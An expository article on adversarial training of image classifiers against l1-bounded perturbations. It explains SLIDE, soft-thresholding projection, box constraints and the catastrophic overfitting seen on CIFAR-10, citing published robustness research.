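# Adversarial training against l1-bounded perturbations and why projected-gradient training can collapse

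## Adversarial training and the l1 threat model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a trained classifier get it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which an attack alters the current batch of images at every training step and the network learns from the altered images. The defence is designed for a particular threat model, which specifies exactly which alterations the attacker may make. An l1 threat model limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers that make up the image. Training against l1 attacks can fail in a way that is easy to miss, because the network still resists the attack used to train it. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

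### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and later work mostly follows them. Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, S for the set of allowed perturbations and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is badly wrong. Training then looks for

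$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss most while the weights are held fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimization by changing the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation. This formula is attractive because a small inner maximum for an image guarantees that no allowed perturbation of that image produces a high loss, whichever attack is used.

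Finding the inner maximum exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size, so training makes do with a search. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and moves every pixel value by the full radius ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

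This single step would give the exact answer if the loss were a linear function of the image and the threat model capped each pixel's change at ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving any result outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. PGD searches more effectively, but training with N steps of it takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training.

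Danskin's theorem says that the gradient at an exact inner maximiser gives the outer problem a valid direction for lowering the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for their networks, partly because the search finds only approximate maximisers, and they relied instead on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. A steadily falling loss is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the loss at whatever perturbation the search returns is at most the true maximum. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the intended objective, and that bound can fall either because the network has become robust or because the search has become worse.

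Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, made this point about FGSM. With FGSM in place of the inner maximum, they argued, a sufficiently expressive network has at least two very different ways of reaching the global minimum of the training problem. One is real robustness. In the other, which they called degenerate, FGSM finds only harmless perturbations while damaging ones remain nearby. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) puts the degenerate case as an inequality:

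$$L(\theta^*, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y).$$

The training loss measures only the left-hand side, so it does not distinguish the two outcomes. In the degenerate case, the attack itself becomes weaker, so memorising FGSM's output is not the full explanation. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models with no defence could easily classify the examples FGSM made against such networks.

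### Norms, radii and what ε = 12 allows

Most work defines the allowed set by a norm, a measure of a perturbation's overall size, and a radius ε that the size may not exceed. For a perturbation with d coordinates the three usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072, and each value is scaled to between 0 and 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an l1 radius of 12 and gives 0.5 and 8/255 as the standard l2 and l∞ radii. These radii are not directly comparable. An l∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8/255, and changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a perturbation with an l1 norm of about 96.

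With an l1 bound of ε = 12, an attacker can change twelve values from 0 to 1, turning four black pixels white and leaving the other 1,020 unchanged. The attacker can instead change all 3,072 values by about 0.004 each, which is almost exactly one grey level. These two perturbations have the same l1 size but very different sizes in the other norms.

| Norm | Usual radius | Twelve values moved by 1 | All 3,072 values moved by 0.0039 |
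|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| l2 | 0.5 | 3.46 | 0.22 |
| l∞ | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1 | 0.0039 |

The dense perturbation is well within the usual l2 and l∞ limits, while the sparse one exceeds them by factors of about 7 and 32, respectively. The l1 ball also contains perturbations between these extremes, such as 120 values changed by 0.1 each.

Images also have a box constraint, which requires every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1 after the change. A value that starts at 0.5 can change by at most 0.5 in either direction, so on a uniformly mid-grey image, using the whole budget requires changing at least 24 values instead of 12. Croce and Hein therefore treat the intersection of the l1 ball and the box as the real threat model. They point out that the box matters far more for l1 than for the other two norms because the l1 radius is much larger.

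FGSM changes essentially every coordinate, so l∞ training does not require choosing how dense a perturbation should be. An l1 attack does require this choice, and SLIDE, an l1 version of PGD, changes a fixed share of the coordinates at each step. Training at only one density does not specifically train the network to resist perturbations of other densities.

### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

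Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given radius. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, but at l∞ radius 8/255 its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Each robust accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds.

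The bound becomes very loose under gradient masking, when adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are of little use for finding them. Gradient masking has misled many researchers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all said to withstand attackers with full access to the network. They found that seven relied on some form of masking, and developed attacks that got around it.

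A simple check for gradient masking is to compare an attack that uses gradients with one that doesn't. The gradient-based attack has more information, so it should do better, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists a failure to do so among the signs of masking. Masking also comes in degrees, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes metrics for its extent.

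Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute the apparent robustness of networks trained on single-step attacks to it. On that reading, masking and the degenerate minimum are the same phenomenon, which produces both useless gradients for the attacker and a low loss for the trainer.

### Catastrophic and robust overfitting

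As early as 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger radii, networks trained with the single-step method FGSM had no robustness against PGD. They attributed this to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. Researchers largely dismissed the method until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that they could fix it by starting the single step from a random point inside the allowed set instead of from the clean image.

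Their CIFAR-10 results at l∞ radius 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts, show that the random start made FGSM training robust only at some step sizes. Starting from the clean image gave 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD, while the random start gave 85.32% and 44.01%. Increasing the step size from 8/255 to 10/255 raised accuracy under PGD to 46.06%, but at 16/255 it fell to 0.00%. Seven-step PGD training with the same engineering speed-ups reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

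Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), a reasonably robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD, on both training and test images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the network's accuracy under FGSM rises sharply at the same time. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, since the two figures, 85.18% and 85.32%, are nearly identical. Running a stronger attack, five-step PGD, on a single batch of training images was enough to detect the drop, and stopping there preserved 38.86% robust accuracy in the run that had otherwise ended at zero.

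The cause of the collapse was disputed from the start. Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations lack variety. From a clean start, FGSM either moves each value by the full ε or leaves it unchanged, so the network may learn to resist changes of exactly those amounts. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations against collapsed networks tended to lie between the clean image and the edge of the allowed set, while those against healthy networks lay near the edge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). They trained with a version of ten-step PGD altered to test this idea. It reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for the ordinary version, and they concluded that variety is not crucial. They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear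 approximation more accurate. They also showed that the random start stops working at larger radii. Longer training makes it fail too. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 the random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th.

Later work mostly supports the second account. Huang and colleagues plotted the loss around training images while a network was collapsing. For the images with the largest gradients, the loss peaked in the middle of the allowed range, so a single long step overshoots the peak. Training on those images alone also made the network collapse sooner. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, likewise trace the collapse to a loss that is not locally linear and to the poor solutions to the inner maximization that result.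 These findings are consistent with the PGD perturbations that Wong and colleagues had found well inside the edge of the allowed range, whether or not their explanation is right.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described a second phenomenon with a confusingly similar name, robust overfitting. They trained with full multi-step PGD and measured robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) on test images. On CIFAR-10 at l∞ radius 8/255, this error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They found the same pattern in l2 training. Early stopping worked about as well as any other remedy they tried.

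In robust overfitting, the network gets worse at resisting the attack it trains on, but only on images it has not seen, so the problem can't be detected on the training set. Catastrophic overfitting shows up on the training set immediately if one tests with a stronger attack. Rice and colleagues also produced robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting. When they cut the FGSM step to 7/255, their network never collapsed, but its robust test error still rose from a best of 53.7% to 59.8%.

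Fast l∞ training has since become competitive, though not entirely reliable. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty methods with the same architecture and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging (which evaluates a running average of the weights) scored 50.49% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, after about 7,000 seconds of training. Five single-step methods came within a percentage point of that score in roughly 2,600 to 2,940 seconds. Three of the five are partly Pan and Yao's own work, including LIET (2025), which removes label information during training. The paper gives no perturbation radius, so its figures are comparable only with one another.

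In these l∞ comparisons, the faster methods are less stable than multi-step PGD training. ELLE, for example, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which was interpreted in the benchmark as susceptibility to catastrophic overfitting. The same runs averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have missed much of the loss in robustness. Croce and Hein reported, however, that standard PGD training also fails at l1 radius 12.

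## How projected-gradient attacks build l1 perturbations

Both parts of PGD, the step and the projection, are simple with l∞ perturbations. With l1 perturbations, the standard step changes only one number in the image, the projection sets small changes to zero, and the box constraint complicates both.

### The steepest step in each norm

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, computed at the current perturbation. If the attack adds a small further change v, the loss rises by approximately $v^\top g = \sum_i v_i g_i$. The steepest step is the v that makes this sum as large as possible without exceeding a chosen length α:

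$$v = \underset{\|v\|_p \le \alpha}{\arg\max}\; v^\top g.$$

Attacks fix the step length in this way because the raw gradient at an ordinary image is usually too small for the attack to make progress (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*). The literature calls the method steepest descent, although the attack increases the loss.

In the l∞ norm every coordinate has its own cap of α, so the best v is the FGSM step with α in place of ε. In the l2 norm the sum is largest when v points the same way as g, so the step is the gradient rescaled to length α. In the l1 norm all the coordinates share one budget, and

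$$\sum_i v_i g_i \;\le\; \max_i |g_i| \sum_i |v_i| \;\le\; \alpha \max_i |g_i|.$$

The attack reaches this upper limit by putting all of α on the coordinate with the largest gradient in absolute value, because the same change to a coordinate with a smaller gradient would raise the loss by less. The table applies the three rules to a four-number "image" with gradient g = (5, 3, −2, 1) and α = 1.

| Norm | Steepest step | For g = (5, 3, −2, 1) | Linear rise in loss |
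|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | α times the sign of the gradient | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 11 |
| l2 | gradient rescaled to length α | (0.80, 0.48, −0.32, 0.16) | 6.24 |
| l1 | α on the coordinate with the largest gradient | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |

Attacks usually take the step in the same norm that defines the allowed set, but an attack can also take an l2 step and then project onto the l1 ball.

For a linear model the single-coordinate step is the best possible attack, as long as one ignores the box. Take a classifier that computes w·x + b and predicts the sign, with labels y = ±1. Its margin on an image is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and by the inequality above the largest reduction within radius ε is ε times the largest absolute weight:

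$$\min_{\|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon} y\big(w^\top (x+\delta) + b\big) \;=\; y(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon \max_i |w_i|.$$

The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the attacker finds the worst perturbation in one step.

A network's gradient changes as the image changes, and recomputing it at each step takes a forward and a backward pass. If each step changes only one coordinate, ten steps alter at most ten of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. No pixel value can move by more than 1, so the perturbation's l1 norm after ten steps is at most 10, which is less than a radius of 12 allows.

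### SLIDE

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, designed SLIDE, short for Sparse l1 Descent, to get around this inefficiency. It starts from the clean image and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image. Ignore any coordinate whose value is already 0 or 1 if the gradient points out of the box.
2. Select the share k of the coordinates with the largest absolute gradients.
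3. Move each selected coordinate by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the amounts add up to the step size.
4. Project the result onto the l1 ball and clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

Tramèr and Boneh state the rule in terms of a percentile q, and k is simply 1 − q. With m selected coordinates and step size α, the update is

$$v_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\alpha}{m}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } m \text{ largest } |g_i|,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

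Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by α times the average of the selected absolute gradients, which is never more than a single-coordinate step of the same length achieves. In the four-number example, selecting two coordinates gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and a rise of 4 instead of 5. But SLIDE can take longer steps, because spreading the change keeps each coordinate's share small enough to fit in the box. It can also update many coordinates with one gradient computation.

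Tramèr and Boneh compared step densities by running the attack for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST (handwritten digit) and CIFAR-10 networks and tracking the loss. When each step changed a suitable share of the coordinates, SLIDE did far better than the single-coordinate version. It was also reasonably competitive with EAD, a slower l1 attack that uses heavier optimisation. At a CIFAR-10 radius of about 7.8, an l∞-trained network kept 19.4% accuracy under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD, while an l1-trained network kept 66.6% under both.

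In their reimplementation for radius 12, Croce and Hein set k = 0.01, which selects about 31 coordinates per step. They scaled the original step size of 2 in proportion to the radius, giving 3.06, so each selected coordinate moves by about 0.1.

These settings limit how sparse or dense the perturbation can be. The first three steps add up to at most 9.18, which is below the radius of 12, so the l1 projection has no effect before the fourth. In ten steps, the number Croce and Hein used for training, SLIDE can change at most about 310 different coordinates, a tenth of the image. A value selected at every step would move by about 1 in ten steps, but the projection starts shrinking it well before then. A ten-step run therefore cannot turn twelve values from 0 to 1 or change all 3,072 values slightly, although the radius allows both.

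The best share also depends on the network under attack. Croce and Hein tried five values of k on twelve CIFAR-10 networks at radius 12, with 1,000 test images and a single run of 100 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the networks, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Network | k = 0.001 (3 coordinates) | 0.003 (9) | 0.01 (31) | 0.03 (92) | 0.1 (307) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
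| Trained on l∞ | 34.0% | 23.6% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Trained on l2 | 47.0% | 37.6% | 32.3% | 45.2% | 65.2% |
| Trained on l1, l2 and l∞ | 71.7% | 64.4% | 53.8% | 51.8% | 64.7% |
| Defence known to mask gradients | 28.2% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 45.4% |

The default of k = 0.01 gave the strongest attack on eight of the twelve networks, 0.03 on three and 0.001 on one. The choice can make a large difference. For the l∞-trained network, measured robust accuracy was 59.4% with k = 0.1 but only 14.2% with k = 0.01. All three networks most vulnerable to k = 0.03 were trained on l1 perturbations. Only one other network was, and 0.01 was slightly stronger against it, so this is at most weak evidence that training on l1 attacks shifts the density at which a network is weakest.

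### The l1 step of Maini, Wong and Kolter

Maini and colleagues kept SLIDE's approach of moving several coordinates by equal amounts but chose the number of coordinates at random. For CIFAR-10, each step of the attack picks a whole number m (k in their notation) between 5 and 20 and moves the m coordinates with the largest gradients by α/m each. With α = 1, one step might move five coordinates by 0.2 each, and another might move twenty by 0.05 each.

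| Setting at radius 12 | SLIDE, as reimplemented by Croce and Hein | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates per step | about 31 | 5 to 20, at random |
| Share of the image | 1% | 0.16% to 0.65% |
| Step size | 3.06 | 1.0 |
| Change per coordinate | about 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Steps per attack in training | 10 | 50 |
| Steps needed to use the whole radius | at least 4 | at least 12 |

Each step of the second attack changes fewer coordinates than a SLIDE step, and the attack needs several times as many gradient computations. Maini and colleagues reported that randomising the number of coordinates changed per step reduced the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh had encountered. Tramèr and Boneh had also randomised SLIDE for training, but over a much wider range of mostly larger counts. For each attack, they drew the share of coordinates to change from between 0.5% and 20%, or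 15 to 614 coordinates on CIFAR-10.

Maini and colleagues also had to account for the limits on pixel values. If the largest gradient belongs to a pixel that is already white, and following the gradient would make it whiter, a sparse attack can select that pixel at every step and make no progress. Their attack therefore considers only coordinates whose change keeps the image within the valid range. SLIDE ignores coordinates stuck at a limit for the same reason.

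### Projection onto the l1 ball as soft thresholding

When a step makes the perturbation larger than ε, PGD moves it to the nearest allowed one in ordinary Euclidean distance. For the l∞ ball this means cutting every coordinate off at ±ε, and for the l2 ball it means shrinking the whole perturbation by one common factor. For the l1 ball the projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every coordinate and sets to zero any coordinate smaller than λ:

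$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max\big(|\delta_i| - \lambda,\, 0\big).$$

This operation is called soft thresholding. It comes from minimising $\tfrac12\sum_i (|\delta_i| - a_i)^2$ subject to $\sum_i a_i \le \varepsilon$ and $a_i \ge 0$, where $a_i = |z_i|$ is the size of coordinate $i$ after projection. Adding a multiplier λ for the budget constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $a_i = |\delta_i| - \lambda$ wherever that is positive, and zero elsewhere. The multiplier is the same for every coordinate because they all share one budget. If δ is already inside the ball, λ is zero and the projection leaves δ unchanged. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the $a_i$ sum to ε.

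Finding λ takes one sort. Arrange the sizes from largest to smallest as $\gamma_1 \ge \gamma_2 \ge \dots \ge \gamma_d$, find the largest number ρ for which

$$\gamma_\rho - \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{\rho}\gamma_r - \varepsilon\Big) > 0,$$

and set λ to the fraction being subtracted. Suppose ε = 1 and the perturbation is (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), which is 0.4 too large. Spreading the excess over all three coordinates would take 0.133 from each, more than the third one has. So the third goes to zero, the other two give up 0.15 each, and the result is (0.65, 0.35, 0). Shrinking everything by a common factor would also bring the perturbation into the ball, at about (0.57, 0.36, 0.07), but that point is further from the original.

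In SLIDE, soft thresholding gradually undoes changes to coordinates that later steps don't select again. Suppose the perturbation has used its whole l1 budget of 12, and the next step adds 3.06 to its norm and leaves 155 coordinates nonzero. The projection then shrinks each of them by about 0.02. At that rate, a coordinate that one step moved by 0.1 and no later step selects returns to its original value after about five more steps. The surviving coordinates are mostly those the attack repeatedly selects by their gradients, so the finished perturbation can have far fewer nonzero coordinates than the attack changed along the way.

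*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) calls l1 projection difficult and earlier l1 attacks heuristic, and uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm instead. Frank-Wolfe finds the point in the allowed set where the linear approximation of the loss is highest and moves part of the way towards it. Because the l1 ball is convex, every point on the line between two allowed points is also allowed, so no projection is needed. The difficulty the paper cites is not computational, since sorting a few thousand numbers takes little time compared with a pass through a network. Frank-Wolfe on the l1 ball alone also brings back the original inefficiency, because the point it moves towards has all of ε on a single coordinate.

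Tramèr and Boneh found that an earlier Frank-Wolfe attack from the same group did worse than SLIDE. They suspected that the cause was its step size, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps taken. They argued that this schedule suits convex problems, but on a network it gives the first few steps too much influence and makes the attack more likely to settle at a poor solution.

### The steepest step inside the box

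Both the single-coordinate step and soft thresholding solve the problem for the l1 ball alone, whereas an image also has to stay inside the box. Croce and Hein worked out the steepest step when both constraints apply:

$$\max_{\delta}\; g^\top\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

Each coordinate now has limited room to move in the direction that raises the loss. The room is 1 − x_i where the gradient is positive and x_i where it is negative. The solution is to go through the coordinates in decreasing order of absolute gradient and use all the room in each until the budget runs out. If r_i is the room in the i-th coordinate of that ordering, then

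$$|\delta_i| = \min\Big(r_i,\; \max\big(0,\; \varepsilon - \textstyle\sum_{j<i} r_j\big)\Big),$$

with the sign of the gradient. No other division of the budget can do better on the linear approximation, since shifting any of it from a coordinate with a larger gradient to one with a smaller gradient lowers the total.

Take the image x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) with ε = 1 and the same gradient as before.

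| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gradient | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Room | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Plain l1 step, after clipping | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box-aware step | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |

The plain step uses the whole budget on the first coordinate, which would raise its value to 1.9. Clipping cuts this back to 1, leaving a change of 0.1 and a linear gain of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The box-aware step also moves the first coordinate by 0.1, but it has 0.9 of the budget left. It uses 0.8 on the second coordinate and 0.1 on the third, for a total gain of 0.5 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 3.1. For a linear model on real images, the box-aware step gives the exact worst case, which the single-coordinate formula misses.

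Efficiency aside, the box therefore makes the steepest step less sparse. For images whose pixel values are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, Croce and Hein proved that the step changes at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2 coordinates on average, where the brackets mean rounding down. At ε = 12 the bound is 18.5 and the exact expectation is about 24.7. The exact figure follows from the room each coordinate has to move, which averages one half, so using up a budget of 12 takes about 24 coordinates. The room in the last coordinate exceeds the remaining budget by one third on average, which adds another two thirds of a coordinate.

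The expected 24.7 coordinates are 0.8% of those in a CIFAR-10 image, close to SLIDE's default of 1%. Croce and Hein therefore saw their result as a partial justification for the denser steps that earlier attacks had adopted for speed. It is only partial because the result assumes random pixel values, which real images do not have. The steepest step changes 24 values on a mid-grey image but 12 on one whose pixels are all pure black or white. The ideal density depends on the image and the gradient, which is an argument against fixing k. Croce and Hein's l1-APGD keeps SLIDE's equal-sized changes but adapts k as it runs.

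### Exact projection

SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues soft-threshold the perturbation to fit the l1 ball, then clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1. The clipped perturbation still fits the l1 ball, because clipping can only shrink a perturbation of a valid image, but it is often smaller than the l1 bound allows.

Suppose a step proposes the change (1, 0.6, 0, 0) to the same image, again with ε = 1.

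| Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | l1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| After soft thresholding | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| After clipping as well | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Exact projection | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The proposal is 0.6 over budget, so soft thresholding reduces each of the two changes by 0.3. Clipping then removes another 0.6 from the change to the first coordinate, which had room for only 0.1. Soft thresholding therefore halved the second coordinate's change to make room for a change to the first that was not possible. Under the gradient of the earlier example, the clipped result has a linear gain of 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the exact projection.

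The exact projection takes the box into account while it chooses λ. With r_i now standing for the room in the direction of the proposed change δ_i, the projected change has size

$$|z_i| = \max\big(0,\; \min(|\delta_i| - \lambda,\; r_i)\big).$$

If the changes fit the budget ε after each is clipped to the box, λ is zero, as it is here, because 0.1 + 0.6 is less than 1. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the sizes of the changes add up to ε. As λ grows, this sum falls piecewise linearly, and its slope changes only where a coordinate leaves the edge of the box or its change reaches zero. Croce and Hein's algorithm sorts these points, at most two per coordinate, and goes through them in order until the sum drops to ε. Its running time grows with the dimension d as d log d, the same as for ordinary l1 projection.

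The exact projection left 0.3 of the budget unused in the example. A projection only finds the nearest allowed point, and the next step searches for further changes that would raise the loss.

Clipping before soft thresholding gives the correct projection in this example, but not in general. For a proposed change of (1, 0.8, 0.5, 0), clipping gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0), and soft thresholding then gives (0, 0.65, 0.35, 0). The first coordinate had the largest proposed change, but clipping reduced it to 0.1, so thresholding set it to zero. The exact projection is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0). The usual order, thresholding before clipping, keeps the first coordinate but gives about (0.1, 0.37, 0.07, 0), which uses only slightly more than half the budget.

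Croce and Hein proved that the usual order never gives a larger perturbation than the exact projection. In their Lemma 2.1, u is the image after the step, A(u) the result of projecting and then clipping, and P_S(u) the exact projection onto the allowed set S:

$$\|P_S(u) - x\|_1 \;\ge\; \|A(u) - x\|_1.$$

This happens because ordinary soft thresholding includes the parts of a change that lie outside the box when it calculates the excess. It therefore needs a λ at least as large as the exact one, so every coordinate ends up at least as close to its original value as it would under the exact projection. The inequality is strict if the step overshoots the l1 ball, soft thresholding leaves some value outside the box, and either the exact projection uses the full radius or the step has moved at least one coordinate to a new value inside the box. The example meets the last condition because the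 second pixel moves from 0.2 to 0.8.

Croce and Hein also simulated the effect on random images, varying how many coordinates each step changed. When a step changed fewer than about 50, projecting and clipping put the result far inside the l1 ball, whereas the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 coordinates per step, and they concluded that it cannot easily explore large parts of the threat model. The simulation probably overstates the problem for SLIDE as they configured it, because each simulated step was as long as the whole radius, about four times SLIDE's step length of 3.06, and shorter steps push fewer values far out of the box.

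Their tests on trained networks also suggest a modest effect. They ran SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues for 100 steps with each kind of projection, on one l1-trained and one l2-trained CIFAR-10 network. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost every case, but they described the improvement for these two older attacks as slight.

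## How training on a fixed-share attack collapses

The clearest evidence of the failure comes from one CIFAR-10 training run at l1 radius 12. Croce and Hein trained a network for 30 epochs on ten-step SLIDE with its default update share of k = 0.01, so each step changed about 31 coordinates. During training, they measured robust accuracy on both training and test images, using the training attack and 100 steps of their stronger l1-APGD.

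At first the network was robust to both attacks. After about 4,000 weight updates, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell close to 0% on both training and test images, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. With a batch size of 128, which is common for CIFAR-10, this would be a little over ten epochs. When Croce and Hein trained with ten-step l1-APGD instead, the network stayed robust to both attacks.

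Some gap between the two measurements is normal, because l1-APGD is the stronger attack on nearly every network. With 100 steps of each attack, l1-APGD left eleven of the twelve CIFAR-10 networks in the same paper with 1.4 to 11.7 points less accuracy than SLIDE did, and the twelfth is known to mask gradients. A fall to nearly zero is far outside that range. The early part of the run also serves as a control, since the network was robust to both attacks before iteration 4,000.

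The run does not show which feature of l1-APGD exposes the collapsed network. l1-APGD takes ten times as many steps as the training attack and, unlike that attack, projects exactly onto the allowed set and adapts its update share and step size. Croce and Hein do not report a 100-step SLIDE test of the collapsed network, which would have isolated the effect of the extra steps.

### Ten steps do not prevent the collapse

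Croce and Hein call this collapse catastrophic overfitting, and its symptoms match those of the l∞ version. But the l∞ version typically occurs with single-step FGSM, and multi-step PGD is the usual way to avoid it.

SLIDE is a multi-step attack, so the l1 collapse can't result from replacing the whole search with a single linear approximation. Someone who learned from l∞ training that taking several steps is safe would have no obvious reason to distrust this run.

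Tramèr and Boneh had already found that multi-step attacks can reward gradient masking, in experiments on MNIST. Most MNIST pixels are black, and their l∞-trained network had learned filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold. At a black pixel, such a filter has a gradient of exactly zero. An l1 attack is allowed to push the pixel past the threshold, but it has no gradient to follow. As a result, the l∞-trained network had a lower loss under gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks than networks trained on those attacks.

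The masked network thus had a lower training loss, although the networks trained on l1 and l2 attacks withstood stronger attacks far better. Training on l1 attacks alone happened not to produce a masked network on MNIST. Training on all three norms together did, and accuracy on gradient-free attacks, which use only the network's outputs, was about 52%.

### A denser step avoids the collapse but leaves robustness low

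Croce and Hein also trained with k = 0.05. Each step then changed about 154 coordinates, and ten steps could change up to half the image instead of a tenth. If the step size stayed at 3.06, each selected coordinate moved by 0.02 per step, down from 0.1. Training with this denser version of SLIDE did not collapse, but the final robust accuracy was only around 50%. The network they trained on l1-APGD had 59.7% robust accuracy in the worst case over five other attacks.

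Low final robustness is a separate failure from the collapse. A collapsed network has almost no robustness, and its accuracy under the training attack is badly misleading. The k = 0.05 network is substantially robust, but less so than a network trained with another attack at the same radius. A check for sudden drops would detect the collapse but not the k = 0.05 network's weakness, which is apparent only in comparison with a better-trained network.

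Croce and Hein attribute the low figure to a weaker training attack. In support they cite their tests of SLIDE at different update shares, where values above 0.01 usually made the attack less effective. Those tests used 100 steps instead of ten and included k = 0.03 and 0.1 but not 0.05. They also look different for the one network in the comparison that had trained only on l1 attacks:

| Attack on the l1-APGD-trained network | Robust accuracy |
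|---|---|
| SLIDE, k = 0.001 | 74.5% |
| SLIDE, k = 0.003 | 70.1% |
| SLIDE, k = 0.01 | 66.6% |
| SLIDE, k = 0.03 | 64.4% |
| SLIDE, k = 0.1 | 65.7% |
| l1-APGD | 61.3% |

Both denser settings were slightly stronger than the default here, although differences of one or two points on 1,000 images are small. Against the three networks trained jointly on several norms, k = 0.1 was 9 to 11 points weaker than the default. The tests support the claim that SLIDE is weaker than l1-APGD at every density tested, but they don't establish that k = 0.05 is a weaker attack than k = 0.01 on a network of the kind being trained.

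The ten-point difference in final robustness may also have other causes. The network that reached 59.7% robustness trained for 100 epochs, whereas the published training curves cover 30. Croce and Hein do not say how long the k = 0.05 run lasted or which attack they used to measure its 50% robustness. Without matched training schedules and evaluation attacks, the difference is only a rough estimate of how much the weaker training attack reduces robustness.

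### Earlier failures of l1-only training

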